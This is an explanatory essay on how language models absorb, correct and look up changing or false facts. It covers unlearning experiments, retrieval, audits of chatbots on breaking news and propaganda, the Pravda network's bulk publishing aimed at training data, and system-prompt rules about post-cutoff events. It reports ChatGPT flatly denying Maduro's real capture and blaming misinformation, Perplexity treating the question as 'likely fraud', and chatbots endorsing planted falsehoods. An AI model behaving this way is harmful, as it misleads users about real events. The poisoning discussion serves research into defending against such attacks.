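In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 on false facts about 50 famous people and then tried to undo the effect. In one version, the false text lowered accuracy from 66% to 46%. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the false passages less likely. It recovered only 21% of the correct answers the model had lost. It mostly replaced false answers with other wrong ones, and overall accuracy fell further, to 35%. A gentler method, negative preference optimisation, recovered 73% of the lost answers and brought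 accuracy back to 63%.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers had a complete list of the false passages and repaired the same small set of weights that they had damaged. The methods also failed on a broader kind of corruption, in which the researchers put famous people's names into unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it above 33%.

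A saved copy of the model from before the mistake can help. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, train this copy on the false documents, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the current model:

repaired weights = current weights − α × (old copy after false training − old copy)

The method often did better than earlier ones, even when it used a copy of the model saved hundreds of billions of tokens before the mistake, but it still requires a list of the false documents. Repeated updates would also require repeated repairs. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that current methods are not ready for this, and that information removed in one language may remain in another.

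According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI told a public figure that it could not correct the wrong birth date ChatGPT gave for him, and could block the date only by blocking all information about him. In another case, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. It stopped after OpenAI gave it web search, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* warns that the false information may still be in the model, so retrieval can hide a stored error without removing it.

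### One change of president by both routes

Suppose a developer updates a model every month and adds new pages to a search index every day. The table tracks Keiko Fujimori's inauguration in July 2026 and an invented page from a month later that says Roberto Sanchez has replaced her.

| Event | Learned in training | Looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Fujimori takes office | The model names an earlier president until the next update | The system can find the reports the next day |
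| A user asks who was president in 2024 | The update may have damaged the answer | Documents from 2024 still give it |
| The page about Sanchez appears | The next update may teach the model the false claim | The page may appear in the search results |
| The developer discovers the mistake | The developer must repair or retrain the model | The developer deletes the page and its copies |

The system still has to choose between documents while the false page is in the index. Suppose a search finds three old pages naming an earlier president, two July reports naming Fujimori and the false page naming Sanchez. Picking the name that appears on the most pages gives the earlier president, and using the newest page gives Sanchez. The system has to set aside the pages from before July and also discount the newest page to answer with Fujimori.

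Retrieval has an advantage because the system can look for reports that ought to exist. With Peru's change rate of about 0.8, the chance of another new president within a month is about 6%. If the system trusts the new page as much as the source in the earlier examples, with a likelihood ratio of 90, the probability that Fujimori has been replaced rises to 86%. It falls back to about 6% if two independent newspapers, each with a 90% chance of reporting a real change, still name Fujimori. An ordinary search does not make this check, so the developer would have to build it in. A developer could also run it before training, as with the earlier proposal to learn only from claims that trusted sources confirm.

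If the check fails and the developer discovers the mistake after three monthly updates, the developer must find every copy of the false page before correcting the weights. The developer can then go back to the model saved before those updates and repeat all three without the false pages. Unlearning would take less compute but is less certain to work. After using either method, the developer should retest related answers. Anyone who has downloaded the faulty model will still have it. To correct the index, the developer has to delete the copies and any entries made from them. Neither repair corrects answers that users have already received.

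### How often a fact must change to be worth looking up

Looking things up also produces errors, so it is not the better choice for every fact. If a developer updates a model once a year and every update succeeds, the average share of the year for which a stored answer is out of date is

1 − (1 − exp(−*h*)) / *h*

This is 31% for Peru's presidency (*h* = 0.8), 9% for an office with *h* = 0.2, and 1% for a fact with *h* = 0.02. Chronos answered 7.6% of the questions about a single date incorrectly. If that were its error rate for every fact, looking up the answer would be better when *h* was above about 0.16, or roughly one change every six years.

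If monthly updates succeeded, the threshold would rise to nearly two changes a year. But LoRA training gave the right answer to only 71% of the same questions, and more frequent updates leave less time for other sources to confirm or contradict a report. A developer therefore has good reason to have the model look up who leads Peru. It is better to rely on the weights for a well-documented birthplace, because looking it up mostly adds a chance of finding a false page.

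## What deployed chatbots do with news they were not trained on

Most public chatbots can search the web for events after their knowledge cutoffs, but they sometimes answer from stored knowledge instead. On 3 January 2026, US forces seized Nicolás Maduro and flew him out of Venezuela, according to The Boston Globe's *Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro arrived in New York after capture* (2026). Hours later, an editor at the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid.

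### A real event denied

ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that it blamed the confusion on causes such as "social media misinformation", and that Claude and Google did not make this mistake. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested that any such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

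Both systems missed a true update and described it as a false revision. WIRED called such answers "expected behavior", because the training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The cutoff explains why the model had stored nothing about the raid, but it doesn't justify denying that the raid happened. The lack of a newspaper report can be evidence against a change, but text that ends in September 2024 could not mention a raid in January 2026 whether or not it happened. The lack of a mention in that text therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the raid happened.

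The cutoff did not prevent a correct answer either. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center's article in the Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), attributes the earlier failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so companies use automatic routing to predict from a question's wording and context whether it needs a search. They do not publish how the routing works. This explanation fits both answers, but the evidence is a single retest, and OpenAI may have changed something after WIRED asked its questions.

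Perplexity's spokesperson instead said that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computation on it, which may have left it with stale data. If that is right, a precaution against dubious questions stopped the system from checking a true claim.

### Accuracy on same-day news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots get recent news wrong. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC News services, and a language model wrote 25 questions for each service. The questions had five answer options and asked for details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with search turned on, giving 12,600 answers.

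In another test, the researchers slightly altered the facts in four days of questions from the US and Canadian service to give each question a false premise. The table combines results from the paper and from their summary of it, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | False premises flagged | Answers citing the BBC |
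|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | – | – | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | – | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | – | – | 0% |

The scores for ordinary questions are high, partly because the questions were multiple choice. With search turned off, the models tested chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a test on one later day, accuracy on the same questions fell from 87% with the options to about 71% when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

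Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. Part of the gap reflects the subjects that BBC Hindi covers, such as local events and transport, but Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to search. When chatbots answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. A chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10% to 12%, and it answered 10%. The chatbot may have reported its source correctly, so some of the errors in this audit may be disagreements between sources.

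The chatbots also relied on different sources. Grok cited the BBC in more than a quarter of its answers and Claude never did, probably because the BBC restricts AI companies' access to its pages and some companies comply more strictly than others. Across all six services, nine of the ten most cited websites were mainly in English.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause, though all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. The chatbot had found no useful material in 39% of the errors, and a related source with different details in 33%. It had overridden what it found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs in only 8% of the errors, which is 123 answers, or about 1% of all answers. So stored knowledge seldom seems to override a report once a chatbot has found it. This agrees with the controlled tests in which models mostly followed the text in the prompt. If ChatGPT did not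 search before denying Maduro's capture, its answer would count as a failure to find useful material.

False premises had a much larger effect. The four chatbots in that test correctly answered 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions, but only 19% to 70% of those altered to include an invented detail. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the most false premises but answered fewer questions correctly than Grok, which often found the right facts by searching even when it had not noticed the error.

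### False claims repeated as news

To find out whether chatbots have absorbed falsehoods, several groups have asked them about claims that fact-checkers had already rejected. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

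The chatbots rejected the false story about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results left it unchallenged more often. The comparison slightly favors the search engines, because a page of links passed if just one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have opened it.

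A chatbot could fail only in part. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video made to look like the magazine's own. Meta AI mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a less favourable result from the British think tank Demos. Demos tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from an organisation that poses as a human rights group. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of a debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected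 that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been available only to developers and had since been retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its finished product.

The table adds three audits from 2025. Lawfare describes NewsGuard's March test of ten chatbots, and NewsGuard (2025) gives the results of another in June. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April, partly to check the March result.

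| Audit | Size | Repeated or endorsed the claim | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 33% | – |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 answers to 13 questions | 5% | – |
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | 330 answers from 11 chatbots | 28% | 60% |
| Demos, reported July 2026 | 50 claims, five models, three languages | 17% | 52% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 180 answers from six chatbots | – | About 75% |

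These figures do not form a trend, because the auditors chose different claims and counted different things as failures. NewsGuard's 40% failure rate for June 2025, for example, includes the 12% of answers in which a chatbot did not respond to the claim. Google complained that the questions in NPR's test were rare and unrepresentative. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as the rate at which ordinary users encounter falsehoods, but it does not excuse the failures.

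A more basic limitation is that these audits tested only false claims. A chatbot that replied "That didn't happen" to everything would get a perfect score, but it would wrongly have denied Maduro's capture. The Stanford audit did test whether chatbots could find true news, but its false premises changed only small details. No audit here mixed surprising true events with equally surprising false ones, so none measured how well chatbots tell them apart.

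Chatbots can still give wrong answers after a correction is published. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims before and after the charity wrote about them.

### Articles published in bulk

Many of these audits grew out of concern about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Its roughly 150 sites produce no original reporting, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). They republish material from Russian state media and sympathetic commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of an open language model, cites a count of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. Researchers suspect that the network mainly targets web crawlers and chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

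According to the theory of testimony, copies like these add almost no evidence, however many there are. They can still influence a chatbot if they fill the first page of search results. Lawfare gives the example of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in a missile strike on Ukraine. Reliable outlets have little reason to write about a man who does not exist, so a search for his name is likely to return mainly the false story. Researchers call this lack of reliable material a data void.

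*LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that such gaps, rather than successful grooming, explain most of the failures. Of its 416 chatbot answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the site to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. Chatbots rarely cited the sites when asked about widely debunked claims. The paper also criticises NewsGuard's 33% figure from March 2025, because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and counted some answers in which chatbots had flagged the claim as disinformation.

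The study is small, with 416 answers from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times across chatbots, locations and repeated runs. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that publishes millions of articles can fill a gap in coverage with its own story before anyone else writes about the subject. Still, the finding suggests that bulk publication probably does little to change what chatbots report about a presidential inauguration, which newspapers everywhere cover, and more to change what they report about an obscure event.

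A chatbot could sometimes treat a lack of coverage as evidence against a story. The death of a Danish pilot in Ukraine would be major news in Denmark, so its absence from Danish newspapers would be strong evidence that the story is false. In NPR's test, ChatGPT did something related when asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan, noting that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

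### Search, training or the question itself

A false answer in one of these audits could have come from a page the chatbot found in a search or from text in its training data. A claim learned in training is much harder to remove. Most audits tested finished products with search turned on and recorded only the answers and citations, which is not enough to determine which source caused a false answer.

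If a false story first appeared after a model's cutoff, the model cannot have learned it from its training data. Many of the stories in NPR's test were only months old, so this probably applies to some of the failures in that test. Citations are weaker evidence of what caused an error. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to reject the false story than in answers that rejected it. The bad sources may have caused the errors, or obscure subjects may have made both bad sources and wrong answers more likely.

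The question itself is a third possible cause. In the Stanford test of false premises, the researchers invented the altered details, so the chatbots are unlikely to have found them on the web or learned them in training. Some models accepted them anyway. When a chatbot goes along with a leading question about a false story, it may likewise only be accepting the question's premise.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group DFRLab, examined the training route directly by searching the Common Crawl archive for propaganda. By November 2025 the archive contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all of them had been in a single monthly crawl of roughly two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. But they could be nearly all the relevant text for a claim that nobody else discusses.

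To test whether propaganda had reached a model's weights, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. Most Pravda pages postdate the model's December 2023 training cutoff, so the researchers used older articles. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl lacks the article text of most pages from a Chinese network, because those pages loaded their articles with scripts that the crawler does not run.

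The RT result is good evidence that the article, or copies of it, was in the training data. It is much weaker evidence about what a chatbot would answer, since a model can complete a memorised article and still call its claim false when someone asks. DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to skew future models, but nobody has yet shown that they have skewed any. Fact-checking articles, by contrast, may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, according to research by Morgan Wack and others cited by NPR.

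Public audits show that deployed chatbots make both errors, as they have denied a real capture and repeated invented stories. But the audits usually cannot show whether the cause was stored knowledge, the decision to search, the search results or the wording of the question. Outsiders often cannot rerun the tests because companies change their products. For example, after NPR sent Microsoft the failed questions, Bing stopped generating summaries for them.

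Some developers of new models are acting before there is a clearer answer. TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda sites, along with other websites under EU sanctions, before training. This is easy to do and probably loses few true updates, since the Pravda network mostly repeats what others publish, but it misses the same claims on other sites.

### What developers tell their models to do

A developer can also give a chatbot instructions about news it has not seen. Anthropic publishes some of its system prompts, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026. When asked about something that may have changed since, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, say that it may be out of date and suggest a web search. Under the same prompt, Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that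 it cannot verify without searching.

Suppose one user tells this model, with search turned off, that Keiko Fujimori became president of Peru in July 2026, and another says that Roberto Sanchez did. The model has no record of either inauguration and should give both users much the same reply. It avoids denying the true update or endorsing the false revision only because it does not try to tell them apart. This makes the reply less useful, and it would score lower in an audit that counts non-responses as failures. The tradeoff seems worthwhile when the chatbot cannot search. When it can, it should look for reports before falling back on this reply.

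Earlier wording in Claude's system prompt was meant to stop the model from denying news it was not trained on. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates* quotes a version from late 2024 under which Claude never describes events as "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate". ChatGPT's answer about Maduro would have broken that rule. A later version, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the model search automatically when asked about current news.

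General rules have not always been enough. Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated in January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that the model might otherwise have denied this, because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. It could therefore mistake a true statement about his presidency for the earlier false claim. Anthropic dropped the line for the next model, which had a later cutoff.

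The prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains a longer notice of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. In the notice, Anthropic gives these dates, links to its statement, and instructs Claude not to deny the suspension. It also warns that things may have changed since and states that Claude knows of the events only from the notice. Anthropic can withdraw the notice at any time, but someone has to write each one by hand, so the method suits only a few events.

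OpenAI's published rules are more general. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from factual errors (OpenAI, 2025). ChatGPT's flat denial in January did not follow that advice. Written instructions are therefore evidence of what a company intends, but only an audit can show whether the chatbot complies. The published instructions are also incomplete. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Outsiders cannot read what Claude is supposed to do when its search results conflict, the situation most of the audits tested.

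The rule about later events also needs care when a new claim concerns a stable fact. A user might tell Claude that in August 2026 researchers found a Kenyan birth record for Barack Obama. Claude cannot check whether anyone announced this, so it should neither confirm nor deny the announcement. But it has no reason to be equally neutral about Obama's birthplace, since one unsupported report should raise very little doubt about it.
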